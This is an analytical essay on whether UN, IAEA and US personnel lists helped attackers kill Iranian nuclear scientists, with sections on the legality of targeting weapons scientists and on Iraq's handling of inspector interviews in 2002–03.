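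### What the attacker already knows

Harack and colleagues write that the tradeoff disappears if intelligence agencies have already discovered everything that a form of monitoring would accidentally give away, because then "there is nothing more to reveal". In the example, if A's spies had already identified all 200 specialists, B would give away no further names by declaring everyone.

The declaration could still be useful to inspectors, because they can act openly on names that a state has supplied, whereas an intelligence service may refuse to share what it knows to protect a source. The state has also put its account in writing, so a false declaration can count against it.

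People who accept all of Coe and Vaynman's reasoning can still disagree about a particular list because they disagree about what a likely attacker already knew. That question needs to be settled first. A critic who shows only that a list contains sensitive information has not shown that it adds to the danger, because the attacker may already have that information. Supporters who point out that a few leading scientists are famous still need to address the rest of the list.

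A declaration would also give new information to a state that already knew most of the names. Suppose B has 200 specialists and A has files on 300 people who might be among them, of whom 150 are. A already has the names of three-quarters of B's specialists, but half its files are wrong. An official list would show A which files were wrong, which 50 specialists it had missed, and who had joined since the files were last revised. Harack and colleagues present their exception as hypothetical, and it probably is for a long list with regular updates. It is more plausible for a short list of senior people whose posts are public.

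The risk also depends on who might read the list, since a small state or a violent group knows less to begin with than a large intelligence service and would learn more from it. If twenty governments receive the list, the danger depends on what the least informed government willing to attack would learn from it, and on who might steal it from the government that protects it least carefully.

Iran's accusation that international inspectors exposed its nuclear scientists raises the same question of whether foreign services had already identified those men by other means. If they had, an official document would have added little, but if not, it could have made an attack possible.

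## Whether official lists contributed to the killing of Iranian scientists

Since 2010, Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of revealing the names of nuclear scientists who were then attacked. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the agency, did so on 2 December 2010. Three days earlier, bombers in Tehran had killed Majid Shahriari, a professor of nuclear engineering, and wounded another scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. According to a news agency dispatch in Trend's *Iran* (2010), Soltanieh said that experts who had cooperated with the IAEA had found their names on UN sanctions lists and now feared for their lives. "Of course the agency is responsible also," he told reporters.

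President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad went further in the autumn of 2011, telling a conference in Tehran that Iran had investigated and found that the IAEA gave the scientists' names to "the Zionists", who used them to kill the scientists. Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists* mentions no evidence for this claim.

That November the IAEA published a long report on the possible military side of Iran's programme, and Soltanieh wrote to Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) quotes his complaint that releasing the names had made the scientists targets for Israeli and American intelligence. He also said that releasing the names broke the agency's rules. Ynet News' *Iran*, an Associated Press story, adds that he thought the scientists' families were in danger too. The agency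 declined to comment. The IAEA report named one scientist and mentioned researchers at three universities without naming them.

The accusation resurfaced in June 2025, days before Israel attacked Iran. On 10 June, Iranian news agencies quoted intelligence officials who claimed that the IAEA had secretly given Israel its confidential correspondence with Iran and the names of physicists whom Israeli agents later killed, according to Vedomosti's *Иран обвинил МАГАТЭ в передаче Израилю секретных данных по ядерному досье* (2025). Two days later, an Iranian outlet published some documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes a request from Israel's ambassador to meet Rafael Grossi, who now runs the IAEA, and an e-mail exchange with a man called Ali, whom the outlet took for an agency employee. JNS,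 which is sympathetic to Israel, found no concrete evidence in the documents, and nothing in its description suggests that they contained scientists' names. Grossi said the stolen material probably concerned an Israeli research centre that his inspectors visit, but this did not address the claim about names.

In November 2026 the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization called IAEA chief Grossi an "obedient agent" of Iran's enemies and accused him of passing on what inspectors learn. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, mentions no claim about scientists' names this time.

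Iran complains both that IAEA staff secretly gave scientists' names to Israel and that scientists were named publicly. It has published nothing that would let outsiders confirm the first claim, but anyone can check whether the UN, the IAEA or a government had publicly named a scientist before an attack.

### Who was on a public list before 2020

The Security Council sanctioned 43 Iranians by name. It listed 12 in resolution 1737 of December 2006, 15 in resolution 1747 of March 2007, 13 in March 2008 and three more by April 2012. The UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025) gives the date each person was listed. The old reference numbers in the three large batches have no gaps, so the Council seems not to have removed anyone, and a scientist missing from the list today was probably never on it.

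TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, gives a timeline of the attacks up to 2020. The table compares this timeline with the UN list and other public documents.

| Scientist | What happened | UN list before the attack | Other public naming before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardeshir Hosseinpour | Died January 2007; cause disputed | No | None known |
| Masoud Alimohammadi | Died in a bombing, January 2010 | No | None known |
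| Majid Shahriari | Died in a bombing, November 2010 | No | None known |
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | Survived a bombing, November 2010 | Yes, 24 March 2007 | The EU repeated the UN entry in its own list |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad | Died in a shooting, July 2011 | No | None known |
| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Died in a bombing, January 2012 | No | None known |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Died in an ambush, November 2020 | Yes, 24 March 2007 | US sanctions, 8 July 2008; IAEA report, November 2011 |

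Hosseinpour may not belong in the table. Iranian authorities blamed a gas leak for his death, while Stratfor, a private American intelligence firm, said Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had killed him. The others were clearly attacked, and most observers attribute the attacks to Israel. Israel rarely confirms such operations, and the United States denied any part in these attacks.

Two of the seven men were on the UN list, both under resolution 1747. Soltanieh's complaint of December 2010 therefore fits Abbasi-Davani but not Shahriari, who was killed the day Abbasi-Davani was attacked and was on no UN list. When Ahmadinejad spoke in 2011, attackers had killed three scientists since the start of 2010, and the Security Council had named none of them. The IAEA report that provoked the November letter came out after five of the seven incidents. Ahmadi Roshan was killed two months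 later, but his name was not in it.

Rezaeinejad's killing is the hardest to explain by any list. Radio Zamaneh describes him as a graduate student in electronics with no part in the nuclear programme, while other reports connect him with switches that could trigger a warhead. Whether the attackers mistook him for someone else or knew of secret work, they acted on information that the Security Council and the IAEA had not made public.

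### Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Fakhrizadeh had more public exposure than any of the others. He was the executive officer of the AMAD Plan, which the IAEA believes was an organised effort to develop a nuclear weapon until Iran's leaders halted it in late 2003. He later founded the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials), which employed many of the same people.

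In March 2007 the Security Council listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as a senior Defence Ministry scientist and former head of the Physics Research Centre, where the programme was once based. The entry contains two passport numbers, both marked unconfirmed, but no date of birth or address. It also records that Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview him about the centre. It gives no reason for the refusal, so fear of attack and concealment are both possible motives, as they are for North Korea's refusal to list its sites.

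That note supports part of Soltanieh's complaint. Inspectors asked to speak to a man, and their request became part of the public case for sanctioning him. He had not cooperated with them, so his case is not an example of the danger Soltanieh described, but any scientist whom inspectors want to question could attract attention in the same way.

In its November 2011 report, the IAEA (2011) named him, said he had kept his leading role after 2003, listed the organisations he had run, and identified the site to which he had moved his office that February. Most of this came from governments. The agency cited information from more than ten member states, one of which had told it about the move. At least that government therefore knew where he worked before the agency made the location public.

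An earlier exchange between Iran and the IAEA may have been more useful to an intelligence service. In 2008 the agency showed Iran documents, supplied by a member state, about suspected weapons studies. Iran called them forged but acknowledged that some of the people, places and organisations in them were real. The agency recorded this without publishing which names Iran had confirmed, but even a general acknowledgement helped the government that supplied the documents check its own files.

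Probably none of these documents led Israel to Fakhrizadeh. According to TRT World, he had been a target of Israeli intelligence for 15 years when he died. That would be since about 2005, before the UN, the United States or the IAEA report named him. The date is uncertain because news reports about Israeli operations rely heavily on anonymous officials. He survived for more than thirteen years on the UN list, which suggests that something other than knowledge of his name determined when the attack took place.

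### The deaths in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran openly and killed scientists in their homes on the first night. Counts of the dead differ because they cover different periods and different people.

| Source | Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRT World | 6 | Scientists reported dead on the first day |
| Channel 12, an Israeli broadcaster | 10 | Scientists whom Israel killed in the first phase |
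| The Israeli army | 11 | Those it named as senior scientists in the nuclear project |
| Institute for Science and International Security | 19 | The army's 11 and eight more from Iranian media |
| The Telegraph, a British newspaper | More than 30 | Researchers, without a published list of the dead |

The Channel 12 count comes from The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia*, and the Bosnian newspaper Avaz reports the Telegraph's count. The total of 19 comes from *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American organisation that has studied Iran's programme for many years. The eight people it adds to the army's list are a mixed group. One was married to a scientist on that list, and another, an AI specialist, may have died only because a nearby building exploded. Sources disagree about whether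 a third worked on AI or international relations. The eleven on the army's list are therefore the best group for testing whether official lists influenced Israel's choice of targets, although the army had reason to publicise only the deaths it thought it could justify.

The next table covers those eleven, plus three men killed during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Only Abbasi-Davani was on the UN list, and the IAEA named none of them in its 2011 report.

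| Scientist | Position or field | US sanctions before death |
|---|---|---|
| **June 2025** | | |
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | Former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization | 2012 |
| Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi | President of Islamic Azad University | 2019 or 2020 |
| Mansour Asgari | Former head of research at SPND | March 2019 |
| Akbar Motalebizadeh | Chemist; former head of an SPND group | March 2019 |
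| Saeed Borji | Explosives and metals specialist | March 2019 |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | Pulsed-power specialist | March 2019 |
| Mohammadreza Seddighi Saber | Head of an SPND explosives group | May 2025 |
| Ali Bakouei | Physicist | None known |
| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | Nuclear engineer | None known |
| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | Nuclear engineer | None known |
| Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi | Nuclear physicist | None known |
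| **2026 war** | | |
| Jabal Amelian | Head of SPND | Unclear |
| Ali Fouladvand | Head of research at SPND | Unclear |
| Mohammad Reza Kia | Nuclear engineer | Unclear |

The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program* reproduces the full text of the March 2019 sanctions, which confirms the four entries for that month. The other American dates come from the Institute for Science and International Security, which says that the Treasury sanctioned Tehranchi in 2019 and the Commerce Department blacklisted him in March 2020. The March 2019 announcement, however, does not name him.

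The 2026 deaths are less well documented. Salem and Shalev report in *EUA e Israel querem eliminar conhecimento nuclear do Irão* that Amelian died in the first wave of strikes and Fouladvand about a month later, in a strike that killed nine people. All they could find about Kia was some scientific papers, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study between 2010 and 2017. The United States had sanctioned SPND as an organisation, but Salem and Shalev do not say whether it had sanctioned any of the three men personally.

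### Whether being listed made an attack more likely

Seven of the eleven victims in June 2025 had been under American sanctions, a much larger share than among the earlier victims. In March 2019, the United States sanctioned 14 people connected with SPND and said the organisation had employed as many as 1,500. Four of the 14, or 29%, were killed in June 2025. The other seven victims on the army's list also had links to SPND, and they were about 0.5% of the remaining 1,486 or so. On these figures, the people named in that announcement were roughly 60 times as likely to be killed as their colleagues.

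That comparison does not show that the sanctions caused anyone's death. The Treasury chose managers and specialists whose work it considered dangerous, and Israel was looking for similar people. At least six of the Israeli army's eleven had been senior managers at SPND, and the average age of the eleven was 60. To isolate the effect of the list, researchers would have to compare sanctioned managers with equally important managers whom Washington had overlooked, and nobody outside the intelligence services can identify the second group. The other ten people in the March 2019 announcement are not among the Israeli army's eleven.

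The UN list gives weaker support to Iran's case. Going by the job descriptions, about 20 of its 43 people did nuclear work, such as running the enrichment plant at Natanz or making centrifuge parts. Only two of them, Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh, appear in the tables of victims, and both had links to weapons research. The list included many plant managers, but the attackers chose people who knew about explosives, neutrons and warhead design, most of whom the Security Council had never named.

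Some of the overlap comes from shared intelligence. In 2018 Israel removed a large archive of AMAD records from a warehouse in Tehran. A year later the State Department said the archive had revealed the names of some of the people it was sanctioning. The Institute for Science and International Security found Asgari's name in the record of a committee meeting from 2000, and found that Motalebizadeh and Borji had attended a meeting on 30 August 2003. The Americans could therefore have learned about a scientist from papers that Israel already had. In that case, Israel would have learned from the sanctions only that the United States also considered him important.

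The timing of the May 2025 sanctions also suggests that the lists came after the intelligence. Seddighi Saber was sanctioned about a month before his death. Channel 12 reported that Israel had chosen ten of the scientists in November 2024, six months before the sanctions. It is unclear whether he was one of the ten, but in April 2012 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, citing intelligence sources, had already named him as having worked on a weapons experiment. The sources said that the IAEA knew his identity.

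Hashemitabar's case comes closest to what Iran alleges about inspectors. In December 2011 the Associated Press reported that Iran had identified him to the IAEA as working in the nuclear programme but had ruled out letting IAEA experts question him. The AP's headline credited the story to diplomats. A name Iran had given to inspectors had therefore reached the press, even though Iran was trying to prevent him from being questioned. Israel killed him and his wife thirteen and a half years later. By then the United States had sanctioned him and Israel had obtained the archive, so the 2011 story may have made no difference. But if a similar disclosure had identified someone unknown to other governments, they could have begun watching that person immediately.

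### What Israel had gathered for itself

Israel had its own targeting list in 2025. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in Jewish World Review, found that Israeli analysts had listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran and then cut the list to about a dozen. They drew on decades of espionage to build dossiers on each man's work, movements and home. *Inside 'Operation Narnia,' the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn't Pull Off*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in To Vima, describes a November 2024 meeting where 120 intelligence and air force officials chose more than 250 targets, including scientists, nuclear sites and missile launchers.

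According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, the analysts sorted the scientists into four tiers, with the top tier for people who had the most critical military knowledge and would be hardest to replace. No official list contains such a ranking. The UN entry for Abbasi-Davani gives two possible birth years, a birthplace and a job title, but not his home address, which someone attacking him there would have needed.

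These accounts rest largely on Israeli officials who wanted to show how much their services knew. They had little reason to mention it if a sanctions notice or a leaked IAEA paper first led them to a scientist. The accounts establish that by 2024 Israel no longer needed a public list to find the top scientists. They contain much less about how Israel first learned each name, perhaps twenty years earlier.

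Iranian prosecutors also looked for informers inside the country. After Alimohammadi's death in 2010, the authorities arrested ten Iranians whom they accused of working for Mossad. In August 2025 they hanged Ruzbeh Vadi, who had worked at one of the most sensitive nuclear sites, for allegedly giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. A conviction in an Iranian espionage case is weak evidence of guilt. But the cases fit poorly with the claim that the IAEA was the source, since a colleague could have supplied information about scientists' homes, habits and current assignments that the agency probably never had.

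The public lists may have helped Israel and the United States in another way, by frightening scientists. In 2019 the State Department told Iran's next generation of scientists that they could do other work or risk sanctions. The Washington Times (2019) reported that, according to an American official, the aim was to "stigmatize" SPND and make it as unattractive as possible to join. During the June 2025 war, Israel used social media to tell a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. A scientist who had seen colleagues sanctioned and then killed had reason to take a listing as a threat to their life, whether or not the people who wrote the list intended one.

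Official lists were therefore probably not necessary for most of the killings, and the published evidence does not show that they were necessary for any. It does not rule out a smaller contribution, such as confirming an uncertain identity. Israel is also exceptionally well informed about Iran, and a less informed attacker might have gained more from the same documents.

### Whether a weapons scientist is a lawful target

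Lawyers disagree about whether an armed force may deliberately kill a scientist who designs weapons. The attacks up to 2020 took place outside open warfare, when the law very rarely allows a state to kill anyone on another state's territory. The dispute matters most for the attacks of 2025 and 2026, when the laws of war applied. Under those laws, armed forces may not deliberately attack civilians unless the civilians take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they do so.

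Nils Melzer, the Swiss lawyer who drafted the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on this rule, interpreted direct participation narrowly. To count, an act must normally cause harm in a single step, as firing a missile does. Designing the missile only contributes to the war in general, so the designer remains a civilian. The guidance nevertheless recorded doubts about extreme cases in which one person's expertise might decide a war, citing the nuclear experts of the Second World War.

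W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, took the opposite view in a 1989 memorandum. He argued that the civilians of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, were important enough to be legitimate targets. He also cited the Allied bombing of Peenemünde, the German rocket centre, where killing the scientists had mattered as much as destroying the rockets. Melzer's view would protect nearly all the professors among the eleven. Under Parks's reasoning, much would depend on how close Iran was to a bomb. According to Salem and Shalev, American intelligence found no evidence that Iran was trying to build one.

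Some of the dead may not have been civilians. News reports described Seddighi Saber as a senior officer of the Revolutionary Guards, and unnamed Western officials said Minouchehr belonged to the armed forces. Members of the armed forces can generally be attacked lawfully, even when asleep at home. The distinction between civilians and members of the armed forces is hard to apply in a programme that drew on universities, and ten of the eleven men had held university posts.

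An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the first strike aimed at Seddighi Saber hit his home in Tehran while he was away and killed his 17-year-old son. Seddighi Saber came home for the mourning ceremony, and another strike killed him and 15 civilians, four of them children. The Washington Post, working with the investigative group Bellingcat, also confirmed that one of the strikes on scientists killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby.

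If a state's personnel declaration describes someone as one of its leading specialists in a forbidden field, an enemy that accepts Parks's view could cite the declaration to justify killing that person.

### How Iran protected the survivors

After the June 2025 war, Iran moved most of its surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses, according to an Iranian official quoted by the Telegraph, whose account Avaz relays. Iran also stopped many of them teaching and gave their university posts to people with no connection to the nuclear programme. It stopped relying on a single Revolutionary Guards unit for their security because officials no longer knew whom to trust. Officials asked the scientists whether they still trusted their bodyguards and replaced the guards of those who said no. Israeli experts said that Iran had given each key scientist at least one deputy so that work could continue if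 the scientist died.

The Telegraph also said that it had obtained the names of more than 15 survivors from Israel's secret targeting list of about 100. Israeli analysts called the new generation "dead men walking".

When scientists hide for their own safety, verification becomes harder, because the disappearance of experts is a less reliable warning sign. Dozens of people in Iran may now have dropped out of sight because they feared being killed, and inspectors could not tell from their absence whether they were hiding from an attacker or working on a bomb. To find out, inspectors would have to ask Iran where the scientists were, and the answer would be very useful to Israel.

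In November 2026 the United States was offering up to $20 million for details of Iran's nuclear programme, and The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the offer covers scientists and their whereabouts. The United States would have little reason to pay for information about the scientists if it already had a complete and current list of them. Israel knew a great deal about the leading scientists before June 2025, but deaths, promotions and moves have since made older files less reliable. A new official declaration might therefore reveal more than one would have before the war.

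Iran's foreign minister asked the IAEA and the UN to condemn the reward. In a letter to the agency, Iran stressed that information about its programme must stay confidential and not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also said that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Since June 2025, the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station. It does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan or what has happened to the highly enriched uranium Iran had before the war.

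Iran has an interest in citing danger as its reason for refusing to let inspectors interview scientists, and it had already refused them an interview with Fakhrizadeh before the killings began. But the killings have made the excuse more believable. They have also given scientists their own reasons to avoid inspectors, and made them depend for protection on a state that decides where they live, who guards them and whom they may meet.

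## How Iraq put pressure on scientists whom inspectors wanted to interview

Iran's surviving scientists depend on their government to protect them from a foreign attacker, but scientists in Iraq in 2002 were more likely to be harmed by their own government. UN inspectors had a right to the names of everyone who had worked on Iraq's weapons and to question them in private. But most of the scientists they approached refused to speak without an Iraqi witness.

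### What resolution 1441 demanded

The Security Council adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, when no inspectors had worked in Iraq for almost four years and the United States was threatening war. The resolution gave Iraq a final chance to show that it had disarmed. The inspectors came from UNMOVIC and, for the nuclear programme, the IAEA.

Paragraph 7 of the resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA the right to a list naming "all personnel" connected, then or in the past, with Iraq's work on ballistic missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The demand had no limit on rank or date, so it could cover a laboratory technician who had left weapons work in the 1980s. Iraq also had to submit a general declaration about its weapons to the inspectors and the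 Security Council, but the resolution gave only the inspectors a right to the names.

Paragraph 5 required "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone the inspectors wished to interview. Inspectors could choose the place, exclude Iraqi observers, hold interviews abroad and help relatives travel. A scientist interviewed abroad would hardly have felt free to talk while their children were still in Baghdad.

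An earlier draft would have barred Iraqi observers from interviews. The final text let the inspectors decide whether observers could attend, but the inspectors were unwilling to force anyone to be interviewed alone, so in practice the scientists decided. The government could therefore hold it against scientists who agreed to speak alone.

Paragraph 10 asked other governments to recommend people to interview, so when inspectors requested a particular scientist, Iraqi officials could reasonably suspect that the name had come from a foreign intelligence service.

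### The list of December 2002

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat in charge of UNMOVIC, asked for the names on 12 December in a letter to General Amir al-Saadi, a presidential adviser. Five days later the inspectors' spokesman, Hiro Ueki, told journalists that the list should run from the top "down to the level of scientists and engineers", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That was narrower than "all personnel" because it left out technicians, clerks and guards.

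Iraq delivered the list on 28 December. It contained more than 500 names, according to a joint press statement by the two inspectorates (IAEA, 2002). In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) counted 117 people in the chemical field, 120 in the biological field and 156 in missiles. These add up to 393, so a little over 100 must have come from the nuclear programme.

Blix called this "an inadequate response". The list left out people whom Iraq itself had named in earlier declarations, as well as many whom inspectors had interviewed in the 1990s or found in Iraqi documents. In *An Update on Inspection*, delivered on 27 January, Blix (2003) said that UNSCOM, his organisation's predecessor, had known of more than 3,500 people in the same three fields. Iraq had named about one-ninth as many. It added about 80 names after he raised the matter in Baghdad that month.

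Blix could judge the list only because he had inherited UNSCOM's files. A new inspectorate without records of earlier interviews might have accepted the 393 names as complete. The files also let UNMOVIC choose people to interview without waiting for Iraq to name them. If inspectors asked for someone missing from the list, Iraqi officials would learn that leaving the name off had not hidden that person.

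Blix wanted the names partly because they might show that people who had once made weapons now worked in peaceful jobs, which would support Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended. He rejected Iraqi suggestions that the request was a spying operation.

In February, Iraq became more forthcoming about people who could support its account of destroying its remaining banned weapons. It said it had done this in the summer of 1991 without inviting UN inspectors to watch, and it had few documents to prove it, so it had a reason to identify witnesses. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, reported that a letter of 12 February named 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) states that Iraq also sent lists for biological weapons and missiles that month. On 7 March, Blix (2003) argued in *Oral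 introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that a government that still knew who had destroyed the weapons must also have records of the quantities.

### Minders and private interviews

In the 1990s, inspectors sometimes questioned scientists in groups of 25 with minders present, according to a Guardian report reprinted in Dawn. The inspectors thought several senior scientists were lying, and one often wept or shouted at them. Questioning people in a group hides which person the inspectors care about, but nobody can safely reveal what the government wants to conceal while a minder is listening. Blix said that UNSCOM had learned a great deal from interviews, though officials who sat in and interrupted had clearly intimidated some scientists.

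After inspections resumed in November 2002, Iraq sometimes sent five minders for every inspector on a site visit. In January 2003, it agreed to reduce this to about one per inspector.

The first interview to become public took place on 24 December at a technological university in Baghdad, where an IAEA team asked to speak privately to a professor who had worked in the old nuclear programme. UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* quotes Ueki as saying the team used an office chosen at random, with no cameras or recording equipment. The professor asked for a witness, and an official came from the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors. Afterwards the professor spoke to journalists, who published his name. Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* (2002) quotes him as saying, "We have nothing to hide in Iraq."

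The inspectors had chosen the room at random, which made it harder to bug, but they had asked for this professor specifically. The IAEA had recently moved towards such targeted requests. Its spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, said that inspectors could now hold one-on-one interviews "in a more strategic way", instead of questioning many people who might know nothing useful (IAEA, 2002). This saved time, but each request revealed more about the inspectors' interests.

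Gwozdecky said the agency would not disclose whom it was interviewing. But four days later, the joint statement that announced Iraq's list also named a metallurgist whom the IAEA had questioned. Ueki was clarifying an earlier statement about that interview. He explained that the man had not worked in the old nuclear programme and that the inspectors were not claiming Iraq had a secret one. The metallurgist's name may already have been public, but the episode gave other scientists a reason to want their own record of what they said.

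In January UNMOVIC began asking for private interviews, and scientists kept refusing. According to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003), an IAEA team flew by helicopter to a former nuclear facility in the north to interview someone in private. Officials from the monitoring directorate flew with the team. The person declined to be interviewed in private, and the interview went ahead with one of the officials present.

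The next table tracks the requests until the inspectors left in March. The final figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, and the count for 28 January comes from another joint statement that the IAEA (2003) published.

| Date of count | People asked for a private interview | Private interviews accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2003 | 11 | 0 | Blix |
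| 28 January | 16 | 0 | IAEA |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | Blix |
| End of inspections | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Association |

Blix's figure for 27 January was probably a few days old, since the inspectors can hardly have made five new requests overnight.

Scientists agreed to private interviews in bursts. On 20 January Iraq promised to encourage them to accept, but for more than two weeks nobody did. Then three people who had refused changed their minds just before Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, arrived for talks on 8 February. UNMOVIC learned of these three acceptances from the Iraqi government. Nobody else accepted in the following days, but seven people did in the week before Blix's briefing of 7 March, when Iraq was also trying to show progress on other matters.

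This pattern suggests that the scientists were waiting for permission or following an instruction. If each had decided independently, there would be little reason for so many to change their minds when the government needed good news. But the numbers are small, and the scientists may also have been responding to the approach of war.

Blix still called the first three private interviews informative. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes three others, with a senior scientist, a missile expert and a chemical engineer, which lasted two and a half to four hours. But Blix doubted that inspectors could rule out government influence over any interview inside Iraq.

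### The plan for interviews in Cyprus

American officials pressed for interviews abroad, where they hoped a scientist might reveal a hidden weapons site. In January 2003, TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that UNMOVIC would begin inviting scientists to Cyprus within days. The resolution allowed this but did not specify how it would work.

American officials wanted Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, to make full use of his power to take scientists out of Iraq for interviews, but he insisted that they must agree to go. "We are not going to abduct anybody," he said. Agreeing was risky, though, because it would show the Iraqi government, which might punish them, that they wanted to speak without it listening. Forcing scientists to go would have avoided this problem, since nobody could be blamed for obeying, but the UN would have been seizing people accused of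 no crime.

Relatives were a harder problem. The resolution mentioned "family members" without defining them. Inspectors might have taken a scientist's spouse and children to Cyprus, but probably not parents, siblings and cousins, and anyone left behind could have become a hostage. The IAEA also recognised that families would have to give their own consent to leaving.

Nor was it clear what would happen after the interview. Cyprus agreed to host the meetings but refused to grant asylum, though Britain and the United States had offered to take people. ElBaradei said he would interview scientists abroad if he had assurances that they could either obtain asylum or return safely to Iraq. Only Iraq could offer safety at home, and its promise would be worth little to someone who feared the government. (Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty tries to settle asylum in advance, but only for whistleblowers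 and their families.)

UNMOVIC was still working out the arrangements for interviews abroad at the end of February. On 7 March Blix said he intended to request them "shortly". The war began on 19 March, before any had taken place.

### Whether scientists were intimidated

The strongest evidence of intimidation comes from the 1990s, when inspectors saw officials interrupt interviews and saw how scientists reacted. Much of the detail about late 2002 comes from one defector, an unnamed engineer quoted in *Iraqi scientists remain tight-lipped in weapons inquiry* (Isham and Ross, 2003).

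A defector said that officials had threatened scientists' families. If a scientist went abroad to talk, relatives who stayed in Iraq would suffer, even if the immediate family had left too. By his account, many weapons scientists lived with their families in a guarded compound in Baghdad. In October 2002, members of the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam, replaced the ordinary police officers there. At about the same time, the authorities detained between seven and ten scientists whose loyalty they doubted, and released most of them within two months. One died in a car crash less than a week after being released, and the defector thought the authorities had killed him as a warning.

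He also said that scientists had to sign two contradictory pledges. In one, they promised to cooperate with the inspectors, and Iraq sent the UN a copy. In the other, which the security services kept, they promised to hide information from the inspectors. The UN could have checked his account of the first pledge by looking for the copies.

Isham and Ross report that American intelligence officials had confirmed some details of the defector's account, and that according to UN sources, one scientist who met inspectors that week took an hour to stop shaking. But the defector apparently was not a weapons scientist himself, though he was close to several, so some of what he said must have been second-hand. He was also a source for the 5 February speech in which Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the American case against Iraq. Powell's claims about threats to scientists and the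 defector's interview are therefore not two independent accounts. The speech's main claim, that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons, turned out to be wrong.

After the invasion, American investigators could question the scientists without interference from Saddam's officials. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons and for evidence of past programmes. Its first head, David Kay, had led inspections in Iraq in 1991. On 2 October 2003, he told Congress that scientists and officials had admitted deliberately withholding information from the UN (Kay 2003, *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report*). Scientists said they had been told to conceal Iraq's ability to make fuel for banned missiles. One had hidden biological samples at home but refused to hide a larger collection.

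This evidence supports the claim that officials instructed scientists to hide things. It does not confirm the defector's accounts of detentions, pledges or a staged car crash, and the man who refused to hide the larger collection survived and told Kay's team about it. People questioned by an occupying army had a reason to say they had acted under orders. Kay described his findings as a snapshot of unfinished work.

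### Other reasons to want a witness

Even scientists who had not been individually threatened might want an official present at an interview. Blix suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. If a secret site was discovered after a private interview, the scientist could not show that they hadn't revealed it. A minder or a tape recording would provide evidence of what the scientist had said.

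This explanation still depends on fear of the government, because it assumes that the minder protects the scientist from the government that sent him. Some scientists may instead have feared the inspectors. They had heard Iraqi officials accuse UNMOVIC of asking questions for foreign intelligence services, and the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence in the 1990s. A loyal scientist might have refused to speak alone to a suspected spy. A more cautious one might have thought the accusation false but realised that the government could use it against anyone who met inspectors privately.

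Scientists also had good reason to worry about being misquoted, as the metallurgist's case shows. Some asked to record their interviews, and a tape could have settled arguments about what they had said. But Blix thought that testimony would be most credible without a recording or a third person present. The security services could also demand to hear any tape.

Some people may have had crimes to hide. Kay said his inquiry into suspected experiments on humans was moving slowly because Iraqis who knew about them feared prosecution. That fear would have given them a reason to stay silent before the war too, even without government pressure.

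Iraq had no banned weapons left, so it is harder to explain why it would want to control the interviews at all. One common explanation is that Saddam wanted to keep his enemies uncertain about his arsenal. Another is that he wanted to protect himself. In the late 1990s, UNSCOM's investigation of how Iraq hid its weapons led inspectors to the security organisations that protected him from coups and assassination. He had reason to keep outsiders away from those organisations even if they were no longer hiding weapons. This fits Coe and Vaynman's view that he feared the United States would use inspections to overthrow him.

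That explanation was developed for the disputes of the late 1990s, and it is less certain that it explains the refusals of 2003. But it would account for pressure on scientists who knew nothing about an active weapons programme. Inspectors might have asked them which people had collected documents from the laboratory, which unit had guarded the building and where its officers had come from. Truthful answers could have helped someone planning an attack on Saddam.

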